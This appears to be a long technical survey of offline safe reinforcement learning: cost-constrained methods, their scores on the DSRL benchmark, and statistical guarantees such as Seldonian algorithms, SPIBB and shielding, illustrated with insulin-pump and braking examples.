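Randomising a subset of decisions can correct a mistake that ordinary records never would. Suppose the company in the braking example flips a coin on each of 500 trips to choose between light and hard braking. It would expect about 52 crashes in 250 trips with light braking and 26 in 250 with hard braking. The difference of 10.5 percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so 500 randomised trips would usually be enough to show that hard braking is safer, while five million ordinary records would still show the opposite.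 A hospital can't ethically randomise a treatment that its doctors believe is harmful, but it can do so where they are unsure, as with the timing of vasopressin.

Randomising also means the analyst knows the exact probabilities for importance sampling and doesn't have to estimate them. Over a long sequence of decisions, though, few patients will still match the policy being tested. With two options and a coin flip at each of 18 decisions, a patient has one chance in 262,144 of matching a given sequence. It makes more sense to randomise one or two important decisions, or to assign each patient at the outset to the policy or to usual care.

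The second design is the usual prospective trial. If the vasopressin policy lowered the odds of death by 19%, from the 41% mortality in the test hospitals, a trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a large trial, but smaller than the set of records the researchers had already analysed. A trial also measures things that records of past care don't contain, such as whether doctors follow the policy's advice. In the hormone study that Kallus and Zhou used to test their method, a randomised trial had run alongside the observational records, and comparing the two showed that the records were misleading.

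Simulators are cheaper, put nobody at risk, and let researchers check an evaluation method against the truth, as Frost and colleagues did. But a simulator contains only the causes its builders put in. It can show that a method fails when they add a hidden confounder, but not how much confounding there is in real hospital data. Festor and colleagues also note that there is no high-performance sepsis simulator in which to explore safety limits. The diabetes simulator exists because researchers understand glucose and insulin much better than sepsis.

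A good trial result may not hold elsewhere or later. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy may not work well at a different hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment have changed.

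## Learning to respect a cost limit from records

Festor and colleagues set their penalty for hazardous sepsis treatment by trial and error. Methods for constrained decision processes start from a stated cost limit instead. They either work out the penalty that keeps the cost within the limit or rule out actions that look too costly. Both approaches depend on estimating the cost of an untried policy from records.

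### A limit on the average and a rule for every step

Suppose an insulin pump has three dose settings. As before, each ten minutes in the target range earns 1 point, and each ten minutes below 70 mg/dL has a cost of 1.

| Setting | Average reward a day | Average cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90 | 0 |
| Moderate | 105 | 2 |
| Aggressive | 120 | 6 |

If the limit is an average cost of 3 a day, the best policy uses the aggressive setting one day in four and the moderate setting on the rest. It earns an average of 108.75 a day at an average cost of 3. But the wearer typically spends an hour below 70 on each aggressive day and 20 minutes on each moderate day. A rule that glucose must never fall below 70 would allow only the cautious setting.

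In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) call a limit on the average cost a soft constraint and a limit at every step a hard constraint. Soft constraints suit costs that add up, such as wear on a motor, while hard constraints suit harms that are unacceptable even once. Because costs are never negative, a hard constraint is equivalent to a limit of zero on the average cost, but it calls for different methods, since the policy has to act before any cost appears.

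For example, a wearer's glucose may be 110 while enough insulin is already at work to bring it down to 55 within the hour. The cost so far is zero, and the pump can stop but can't take insulin back. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, call such a state potentially unsafe, while most other work calls it *infeasible*. To define this exactly, let $h(s)$ be positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. The worst moment that even the best policy must go through from state $s$ is

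$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t)$$

and the state is *feasible* if this value is zero or less.

### A price on cost

The *Lagrangian method* handles an average limit by putting a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost. With $V_R$ and $V_C$ for a policy's expected total reward and cost, and $d$ for the limit, it solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ V_R(\pi) - \lambda\left(V_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

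On the pump, it would work like this:

1. The price starts at zero, so the learner picks the aggressive setting, which costs 6.
2. The cost is over the limit of 3, so the price rises.
3. When the price passes 3.75, the moderate setting scores higher. At a price of 4, it scores 105 − 8 = 97, against 120 − 24 = 96.
4. The cost is now 2, which is under the limit, so the price falls again.

The penalty per unit of cost ends up near 3.75, where the two settings tie. The correct solution mixes them, but a learner that always picks the higher-scoring setting jumps back and forth. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that Lagrangian methods tend in practice to oscillate, diverge, or become so cautious that they earn almost no reward.

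Learning by trial measures the cost in steps 1 and 4. Offline training relies on a cost critic instead, and its estimates can be badly wrong for actions that are rare in the log. Suppose the log has only a few days on the aggressive setting, and the critic estimates their cost at 2.5 when it is really 6. The estimate is below the limit, so the price stays at zero. The pump then uses the aggressive setting every day, its cost is twice the limit, and no later training step can reveal the error.

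The learner tends to pick actions whose costs are underestimated, just as a reward-seeking learner picks actions whose recorded rewards were high by luck. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) point out in *COptiDICE* that a learner can tolerate errors in the reward estimates if the actions still rank in the right order, but the cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because the method compares it with a fixed limit.

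Adding a second constraint that keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour is an obvious fix, but Xu and colleagues show that it can conflict with the cost limit. If half of the log comes from an unsafe policy, a policy that resembles the log will take unsafe actions. In their tests, one method that gave each constraint a penalty weight raised the two weights in turn until the reward had almost no influence on training. Training only on the safe half removes the conflict but also discards the records with the highest rewards.

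Chemingui and colleagues keep the penalty weight on cost but don't estimate the policy's cost separately. Their method chooses from a few fixed weights using a *bandit* algorithm, which tries several options and gradually favours those that work. Two weights were enough for strong results, and more than five added little.

### Counting unfamiliar actions as costly

Constraints-penalised Q-learning, the method of Xu and colleagues, drops the price altogether:

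1. Train a model of the logged actions that flags any action unlike those recorded in similar states.
2. Fit a cost critic to the records, while pushing its estimates for flagged actions up to about 1.5 times the limit.
3. Fit a reward critic, but count the value of a next action as zero if its estimated cost is over the limit.
4. Train the policy to choose the action with the highest reward value among those under the limit.

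Step 3 changes the usual recursion to

$$Q_r(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(Q_c(s',a') \le d\right) Q_r(s',a')\right]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the model flags the aggressive pump setting, its estimated cost rises from 2.5 to about 4.5 and the policy stops using it.

The method assumes that the model can distinguish familiar actions from unfamiliar ones, but a few recorded days on the aggressive setting might be enough to make that setting look familiar. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, since otherwise the value of zero given to a forbidden action could be higher than the value of a permitted one. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated cost ends up within the limit, but the true cost does so only if the critic doesn't underestimate the cost of familiar actions.

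The experiments used three simulated robots, with a limit on motor torque to make the motors last longer. Each log had two million records, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one with higher rewards. The method got higher rewards than two Lagrangian methods and stayed within the limit. It sometimes stayed well below the limit because the model had mistakenly flagged familiar actions.

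### Reweighting the records

Lee and colleagues keep the price but avoid asking a critic about unrecorded actions. Their method, COptiDICE, works with weights on the records:

1. For the current price, compute how many times more often the new policy should visit each recorded state and action than the logger did. The best weights maximise reward minus the price times the cost, with a penalty for departing from the log.
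2. Estimate the policy's cost as the weighted average of the recorded costs, then replace it with an upper bound.
3. Raise the price if the upper bound is over the limit, and lower it otherwise.
4. Train the policy to imitate the records in proportion to their weights.

The upper bound in step 2 is the highest cost that a slightly different mix of records could give. A setting $\epsilon$ limits how much the mix may differ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. In a one-step problem where 10% of the weighted records have a cost of 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 raises the estimated cost from 0.10 to about 0.145.

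The method assumes that the log contains every state and action that the best policy needs. The designer also has to choose $\epsilon$, and if it is too small, the method still underestimates the cost.

Lee and colleagues generated 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the logger's own cost was 0.09, pessimism kept learners closer to the limit but did not ensure that they met it. When the logger's cost was 0.11, all the competing methods broke the limit badly, including a pessimistic one, since staying close to that logger meant breaking the limit too. COptiDICE generally met the limit in both cases. On simulated robots, a version of COptiDICE without the upper bound often exceeded the limit, even when 80% of the logged sequences were within it.

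### Asking a sequence model for a low cost

A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. The Constrained Decision Transformer applies this to recorded decisions, as Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*:

1. Label each recorded step with the reward and the cost still to come in that sequence.
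2. Train the network to predict the recorded action from these two numbers, the state and the recent history.
3. In deployment, enter the total reward and cost that the user wants, and subtract what has already accrued after each step.

One trained policy can then work with several cost limits, and there is no critic whose estimates could be too high or too low. But the network learns which actions came before a given result, even when luck produced that result. Suppose wearers used the aggressive and cautious settings equally often, and got a high reward with no lows on 20% of days with the aggressive setting and 5% with the cautious one. Given a target of high reward and no lows, the network would pick the aggressive setting 80% of the time, even though that setting misses the target on four days out of five.

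Bai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the result the user requests and the one the policy delivers. The bound grows in proportion to $1/\alpha + 2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest share of recorded sequences that achieve the requested reward and cost. If one sequence in ten does so, this factor is 12, and if one in a thousand does, it is 1,002. Requests for high reward at low cost are least reliable where the log has few examples of that combination. Their version adds an automatically adjusted penalty on cost and gives more weight to sequences that combine high reward with low cost.

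Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the network should treat the two numbers differently, because the reward is a target and the cost is a ceiling. Their method deletes every sequence that went over the limit and adds the unused part of the limit to the cost labels of each remaining sequence. If the limit is 10 and a sequence cost 4, its labels originally ran from 4 down to 0 and now run from 10 down to 6. Every sequence therefore starts with a label of 10, and the network learns what to do with that label from all the remaining sequences, whatever their cost.

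The method needs plenty of safe sequences. Its safety proof also requires the policy's implicit predictions of cost to be very accurate. Over 1,000 steps with a safety margin of 2, the average error must stay below 0.002 per step. Deleting unsafe sequences also removes bad outcomes more than it removes risky actions. If an action causes a violation one time in five, four-fifths of its records may survive the filter.

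### Sorting states by whether trouble is avoidable

FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, aims at the hard constraint. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe its approach and build on it in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. It has three steps:

1. Learn how bad the worst future moment will be after each recorded action, using a score of −1 for a step without cost and a large positive number for a step with one.
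2. Call a state feasible if nearly the best of the actions recorded in such states avoids trouble.
3. Train a policy to imitate the log selectively. In feasible states, it favours safe actions with high rewards. In infeasible states, it ignores the reward and favours the actions with the least future violation.

The policy is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several passes. It can therefore represent logs in which people handled the same state in quite different ways. There is no penalty weight to tune, since each state has only one objective.

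Step 1 replaces the sum in the usual recursion with a maximum:

$$Q_h(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\left(h(s), V_h(s')\right)$$

If an unsafe step scores 25, as in the version by Keswani and colleagues, an unavoidable violation $k$ steps ahead gives a value of $26\gamma^k - 1$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, this is positive only up to 324 steps ahead, so the method would classify a state as feasible if the violation is further away than that. For a pump that adjusts every ten minutes, 324 steps is more than two days, which is ample.

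FISOR assumes that the log contains both safety violations and successful escapes from danger. It uses the violations to learn which states are dangerous, and the escapes to learn which states still allow recovery.

### Results on a shared benchmark

Researchers mostly compare these methods on DSRL, which *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced. DSRL is a counterpart of D4RL with recorded costs. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) describes its 38 datasets, which come from three simulators. Safety Gymnasium supplies 21, in which small robots either run under a speed limit or reach goals, press buttons, push objects or circle among hazards. Bullet Safety Gym supplies eight, and MetaDrive, a driving simulator, supplies nine.

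*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the usual scoring. Each method trains with three random seeds and three cost limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. Researchers divide the cost by the limit, and a method passes if the average is below 1. For the reward, 0 is the worst recorded sequence and 1 is the best. Su and colleagues report these averages, with the reward first and the cost second:

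| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only the safe sequences | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| Constraints-penalised Q-learning | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
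| Boundary-to-Region | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 |

The Lagrangian method's cost was two to three times the limit on average, and 18 times the limit on one running robot. COptiDICE did little better, despite its upper bound on cost. Constraints-penalised Q-learning kept costs low in the driving tasks, but its reward was lower than that of the worst recorded drive. Boundary-to-Region stayed within the limit on 35 of the 38 tasks. Copying the safe sequences also kept the average cost within the limit in all three simulators, so Boundary-to-Region's clearest advantage over this simple method is higher reward, especially in driving.

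Averaging over the three limits makes the scoring lenient. A policy that ignored the limits and always incurred a cost of 34 would score 1.7, 0.85 and 0.425 against limits of 20, 40 and 80. Its average of 0.99 would pass, even though the policy exceeds the tightest limit by 70%. Some policies also pass while doing almost none of the task. On CarButton2, where a car has to press buttons, Boundary-to-Region passed with a reward of −0.01.

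The method failed three tasks, all of which require a robot to circle close to a boundary. The cost was 2.14 times the limit on CarCircle1, 1.90 on CarCircle2 and 1.36 on AntCircle. All eight methods in the comparison failed both car tasks. Su and colleagues blame the datasets, in which high rewards go with high costs and there are too few examples of the precise control that the narrow safe path requires.

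In 2026, Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL, their successor to FISOR, on 26 of the tasks under tighter cost limits of 10 in Safety Gymnasium and 5 in the other two benchmarks. FOCAL replaces the diffusion model with a network that produces an action in a single pass. In deployment, it generates several candidate actions, discards those it predicts will cause a violation, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward.

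| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints-penalised Q-learning | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| COptiDICE | 0.32 / 6.96 | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.63 / 10.26 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

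Of the methods compared, only FISOR and FOCAL passed all 26 tasks. FOCAL took 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps, while FISOR took about 18. But the tests did not include CarCircle1 or CarCircle2.

A policy can pass here without meeting a hard constraint because, as Keswani and colleagues note, the benchmark scores the average cost of an episode. FOCAL's cost of 0.91 on CarButton2 amounts to about 9 units of cost per episode. The score is also averaged over training runs. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's three runs had a mean cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10, which is possible only if one run had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit and the other two had almost none. A developer who trained the policy once could have ended up with the run that exceeded the limit.

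Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add learned estimates of reward and cost to the training of a transformer, a type of sequence model. They report that the method consistently beat strong competitors across the 38 tasks and adapted to new cost limits without retraining. Their theory covers environments in which an action nearly always has the same result, where luck misleads a sequence model least.

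None of these scores measure how well a method copes when the environment differs from the one that produced its records. In DSRL's example code, a single program object supplies the records and then runs the test, so the physics, the sensors and the definition of cost are the same in both. The benchmark does test whether a method can cope with unfamiliar actions and scarce safe examples, but a hospital or a road would also differ from its own records in ways that the simulator leaves out.

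### Records without violations or cost labels

Logs from dangerous work may contain no accidents because someone intervened each time. A supervisor who stops a robot just before a collision leaves a record whose last state is safe but infeasible. Training only on safe records gives a learner no signal to avoid such states.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill the gap with a written description of the danger. Their method, PROCO, has four steps:

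1. A language model turns the description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe, and deliberately labels states close to danger as unsafe too.
2. The researchers check the program on 100 unsafe examples, all of which it should catch, and on the safe log, where it should flag only a moderate share. If it fails, the language model tries again.
3. A model of the environment, learned from the log, simulates short continuations of recorded states. PROCO keeps those that end in an unsafe state.
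4. An existing method such as FISOR learns from the log and the simulated violations which states are feasible.

Xue and colleagues removed every violation from the logs of 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks. FISOR alone passed none of the tasks, and its average cost was 10.7 times the limit. With PROCO, it passed 15, and its average cost fell to 0.60 times the limit. PROCO also raised two other methods from 2 passes to 8 and from 1 to 12. However, it uses 100 unsafe examples, which a log with no accidents would not contain, and safety got much worse without its checking step. Results also depended on the choice of language model.

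In the survival-instinct experiment, ordinary pessimistic learners trained on logs without violations mostly kept costs low because they stayed close to the recorded states. FISOR relies on labelled violations to find the boundary of the feasible region. With none in the log, it treated every state as feasible and optimized for reward.

Other logs contain violations but don't record which step caused them. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, start from a signal that a supervisor stopped the episode. They train a network to predict, after each step, whether the episode will end in a violation, and set each step's cost to the rise in that prediction. If the predictions in a stopped episode are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the steps get costs of 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3, and the last step also gets the remaining 0.1 so that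 the total is 1.

Because each episode's total cost stays the same, the same policies satisfy the limit before and after the change, however poor the predictions are. This holds only without discounting, since moving a cost to an earlier step raises its discounted value. The change gives the cost critic a signal at many steps, so the cost no longer has to be propagated back from a single step.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method in a highway simulator and on a simulated robot arm, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. Violations fell roughly fivefold, and the loss of reward was not statistically significant. For each method, they tried several cost limits and reported the policy with the fewest violations, which is hard to identify without test runs. The method also held up better than its competitors when they shifted the stop signals or flipped a fifth of the labels.

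They caution that the assigned costs reflect statistical links and identify risky situations, not the actions that cause harm. For instance, drivers often brake hard just before a crash, so a network could learn that hard braking predicts crashes and assign the cost to the braking. This is the same causal confusion as in the dashboard light example.

If nobody has marked violations, people can still look at two recordings and choose the more dangerous one. The formula for learning rewards from preferences also works for costs, but it uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the cost of every recording leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank recordings by danger but can't show whether any of them is under a limit of 3. The unit of the learned cost reflects how consistently people choose and has no connection with minutes below 70 mg/dL. To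 set a meaningful limit on this cost, a developer needs some recordings that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable outright.

### What the safety costs in reward

Critics object that these methods gain safety by giving up reward. Chemingui and colleagues say this of FISOR, and results with PROCO give the objection more support. Adding PROCO made FISOR safe on 15 tasks, but the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, not far above that of the worst recorded sequence. Adding PROCO still reduced the reward when all the unsafe records were restored.

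Some of that lost reward could not have been earned by a safe policy. FISOR had earned its 0.50 with a cost more than ten times the limit, just as the aggressive pump setting earns its extra points by causing lows. A fair comparison includes only methods that stay within the limit, and their rewards differ enough to show that caution alone doesn't explain the loss. In Safety Gymnasium, FOCAL earned 0.47 and FISOR 0.33, with the same average cost. In the driving tasks, Boundary-to-Region earned 0.72 and copying the safe sequences earned 0.18, at nearly the same cost.

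On other tasks, no method has balanced reward and cost well. Every method that stayed within the cost limit on the two CarButton tasks, in either comparison, earned a reward between −0.08 and 0.07. Either the limit rules out pressing the buttons at any useful speed, or the logs contain too few examples of doing it safely.

The objection is strongest where a low reward is itself a harm. The cautious pump setting never lets glucose fall below 70, so it would satisfy any limit on lows. But it keeps glucose in range for only 90 of the day's 144 ten-minute periods. Glucose is above 180 for the other nine hours, compared with three hours under the aggressive setting.

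## Guarantees before deployment and what they certify

Researchers can score methods on DSRL because they can run each trained policy in the simulator. But a hospital or a car company needs some assurance before its policy acts. Several methods therefore attach a statistical guarantee to their result, and keep the old policy when the records cannot support one. Depending on the method, the guarantee covers a policy's average reward, the risk of individual actions, or only the make-up of a training set.

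### Testing one candidate on held-back records

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a minimum average reward, $\rho_-$, and an error rate, $\delta$. The probability that their algorithm releases a policy below the minimum is at most $\delta$. It has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded sequences in a training set and the rest in a test set.
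2. Use the training set to pick one candidate, the policy with the highest estimated reward among those likely to pass the test.
3. Reweight the test set by importance sampling and compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average reward.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at least $\rho_-$. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", so that the old policy stays in use.

With Student's t-test, the condition in step 4 is

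$$\bar X - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \ge \rho_-$$

where $\bar X$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ weighted rewards in the test set, and $t$ is about 1.645 for a $\delta$ of 5% and a large $n$.

Suppose the company in the braking example lets a coin choose between light and hard braking on 10,000 trips, and scores 1 for every trip without a crash. The 2,000 training trips will almost always favor hard braking, which avoids a crash 89.5% of the time. In the test set, each hard-braking trip has a weight of 2 and each light-braking trip a weight of 0, and the lower bound on hard braking's success rate is about 87.7%. If the company requires at least 84.3%, the coin's success rate, it gets hard braking. If it requires 88%, the rate that drivers achieve when they can see the ice, it gets no solution, even though hard braking's true rate is higher.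 Hard braking would need about 12,700 test trips to pass the 88% requirement even half the time.

The split protects against chance results because only one candidate is tested, on records that played no part in choosing it. A developer who gets no solution, changes a setting and tries again on the same records loses this protection. A similar problem arises when a company repeats the whole procedure to release a series of policies. The 2015 paper gave $2\delta$ as the upper bound on the chance of at least one bad release over any number of rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. At 5% a round, the risk over ten rounds could therefore be as high as 50%.

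The t-test assumes that the average of the weighted rewards follows a bell curve, which is roughly true only with enough records. Thomas and colleagues also offer a stricter bound that makes no such assumption but needs more data, and a bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the records. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must rock itself out of a valley, the stricter bound never changed the policy with 50 recorded sequences but found improvements with 900. All three versions found an optimal policy with 5,000. In repeated use on Mountain Car, a small grid problem, and an advertising problem built from a company's real data, fewer than 0.6% of releases were bad, below the 5% allowed.

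### Letting the user define the harm

A policy can earn more reward and still cause more harm. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to any harm that a user can measure. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\left(g(a(D)) \le 0\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

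where $D$ is the log, $a(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns and $g$ is positive when the result is unacceptable. For policies, they define $g$ as the new policy's average harm minus the old policy's. The user only has to recognise harm in a recorded sequence, for example by scoring 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and does not need to know which policies cause it.

This form of guarantee also applies to ordinary prediction. On the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, three standard methods for predicting university grades from entrance exams overpredicted men's grades relative to women's by about 0.27 grade points. A Seldonian method kept the difference within the 0.05 limit the researchers had set.

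Their reinforcement learning experiment concerned insulin before meals, for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A common formula sets the dose:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{glucose} - \text{target}}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}$$

A doctor chooses a range for the two personal settings, 8.5 to 11 for $CR$ and 10 to 15 for $CF$. A low $CR$ means more insulin for the same meal, and the bottom of this range caused frequent episodes of low glucose in the simulated patient. On the logged days, the settings were drawn at random from the whole range. The algorithm compared 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the original. Its estimate for a smaller range amounts to an average over the days whose settings fell inside it, plus a correction from an approximate model of the patient. Because there were so few candidates, the researchers ran every test on the full log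 without splitting it, using a stricter error rate of 0.05/28 for each test to keep the overall error rate within 5%.

The experiment ran 200 times for each size of log. The same algorithm without the constraint often chose a range that increased low glucose, even though its reward already penalised low glucose. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such a range, and it sometimes found an improvement with a month of data and always found one with five months. The constraint caused little delay, because the unconstrained algorithm needed about 75 days of data before 95% of its choices were safe, and the Seldonian algorithm began to return new policies regularly at about the same point.

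The researchers then changed the constraint to forbid the new policy from increasing the time spent with *high* glucose. None of the 27 ranges could satisfy this and also raise the reward, and the algorithm returned no solution in all 32 trials. In the original experiment, which constrained only low glucose, the algorithm's choices had increased the time spent with high glucose. The guarantee covers the harm the user specified, and Thomas and colleagues state that it does not address harms the user never considered.

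A test of harm also needs an explicit requirement that the log cover every action the candidate might take, and the 2019 algorithm has one. If the candidate could choose a dose that the log never contains, harm from that dose adds nothing to the importance-sampling estimate, so the estimate is too low. The same gap makes an estimate of reward too low if rewards are never negative, but that only makes a test of reward harder to pass.

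### Keeping the old policy where records are thin

Importance sampling loses nearly all its data over long sequences of decisions. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid it by building the safeguard into the policy itself. Their method, SPIBB, needs the log, the old policy (the "baseline") and a threshold $N$:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state.
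2. Where an action has fewer than $N$ records, give it exactly the probability that the old policy gave it.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the best of the well-recorded actions, judged by a model of the environment estimated from the log.

Suppose the old policy for a pump, in some state, uses the cautious setting 50% of the time, the moderate one 40% and the aggressive one 10%. The log has 100 records of this state, and $N$ is 20. The aggressive setting has about 10 records, fewer than $N$, so SPIBB keeps it at 10%, however good or bad its results look. The other 90% goes to whichever of the remaining two settings has the higher estimated value.

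With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value is at most $\zeta$ below the old policy's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \left(\hat V(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \hat V(\pi_{\text{old}})\right)$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and the last bracket is the estimated improvement. One of the test problems is a grid with 25 squares and 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a total reward of at most 1. With $N$ at 10 and $\delta$ at 5%, the first term is about 181, so the bound allows a loss about 181 times the largest possible loss. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every action in every square. The theorem explains why copying the old policy helps, but it does not certify a policy trained with the thresholds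 used in practice.

The evidence for those thresholds comes from simulations. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs for each problem and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. On the grid, the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible one 0.6. SPIBB's worst policies matched or beat the old policy's score, except with low thresholds on logs of ten sequences. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average but produced disastrous policies fairly often, even from large logs, because some actions still had only one or two records. When the old policy was already very good, only SPIBB's policies remained safe in the worst cases. A looser variant of SPIBB can give a rare action less probability than the old policy did, but never more. The theorem does not cover this variant, but it was usually safer than the original in these tests.

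SPIBB assumes the old policy is known, but nobody can write down the policy of a ward full of clinicians. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds for problems with a finite number of states when the analyst estimates the old policy from the log. The estimate includes how often people chose each action in each recorded state, but not any unrecorded reasons for those choices.

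### Blocking actions whose worst case is too dangerous

Because SPIBB falls back on the old policy, it is only as safe as that policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a *shield*, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the learner chooses among them. Earlier shields needed a trusted model of the environment. This one comes from the log, together with a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and knowledge of which transitions are possible at all. They build it in three steps:

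1. For every possible transition, estimate its probability from the log and put an interval around the estimate. With $N$ records of the action, the interval extends $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta_T)/2N}$ to each side, where $\delta_T$ is the total error rate divided by the number of transitions.
2. For each action, compute the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities inside the intervals and the safest choices afterwards.
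3. Block the action if its worst-case chance of failure is above a threshold $\theta$.

One test problem has 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states per action, which makes 800 transitions. With a total error rate of 10% across these transitions, the confidence intervals for an action with 100 records extend about 22 percentage points on each side of the estimate. If two of those 100 records ended in an unsafe state, the worst-case probability of reaching one is about 24%, so a shield with a 20% threshold blocks the action. With 1,000 records and the same 2% rate, the worst case is about 9%, and the shield allows the action.

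The guarantee is that, with probability at least 90%, every allowed action leaves the policy a way to keep its risk within $\theta$ from that point on. This does not limit the risk of a whole run, because the calculation ignores the risks already taken. Suppose a policy passes through five states, each of which offers a risk-free action and a reckless one with a 19% chance of an accident. With $\theta$ = 20%, the reckless action is allowed every time, because the policy could take only safe actions afterwards. A policy that takes all five reckless actions has a 65% chance of an accident.

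Galesloot and colleagues combined the shield with SPIBB and with a second method that penalises uncertain actions, and ran each version 1,000 times on four problems. The shielded versions generally did better with small logs and about as well with large ones. In a simplified Pac-Man game with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every log size. In a frozen lake problem, shielded policies learned from small logs never reached the goal but almost never fell into a hole.

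In some states, no action met the threshold, so the program allowed the least dangerous action and any others close to it. The guarantee does not hold in those states. Shielding sometimes made the old policy worse as the log grew, because the intervals narrowed and more risky actions met the fixed threshold. Even so, the proof allows for errors from having too few records, unlike many proofs about learned safety filters. The proof in *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025), for example, holds only if learning introduces no error.

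### Certifying the records instead of the policy

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, consider logs without cost labels. Someone can say which of two short clips looks safer, and can occasionally judge whether a whole episode went over its cost limit. Their method uses these two signals to choose safe training data:

1. Fit a network that gives every state a safety score, using the formula that turns pairwise preferences into rewards.
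2. Score each episode by the average over its states.
3. Draw 200 episodes at random from the log and get a yes or no for each: did it go over the limit?
4. Take the 15% of episodes with the highest scores and use the labelled ones among them to test whether more than 25% of the group could be unsafe. If the test rules this out with an error rate of 10%, try a larger share of the log, up to 70%. Stop at the first failure and keep the last group that passed.
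5. Train a policy to imitate the chosen episodes.

About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes will fall in the top 15%. This group passes only if at most 4 of them are unsafe. If a quarter of the group were unsafe, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer unsafe episodes would be just under 10%, while the chance of seeing 5 or fewer would be about 20%. Testing several groups in a row does not raise the error rate, because the procedure can certify a bad group only if it passes the first bad group it tests, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

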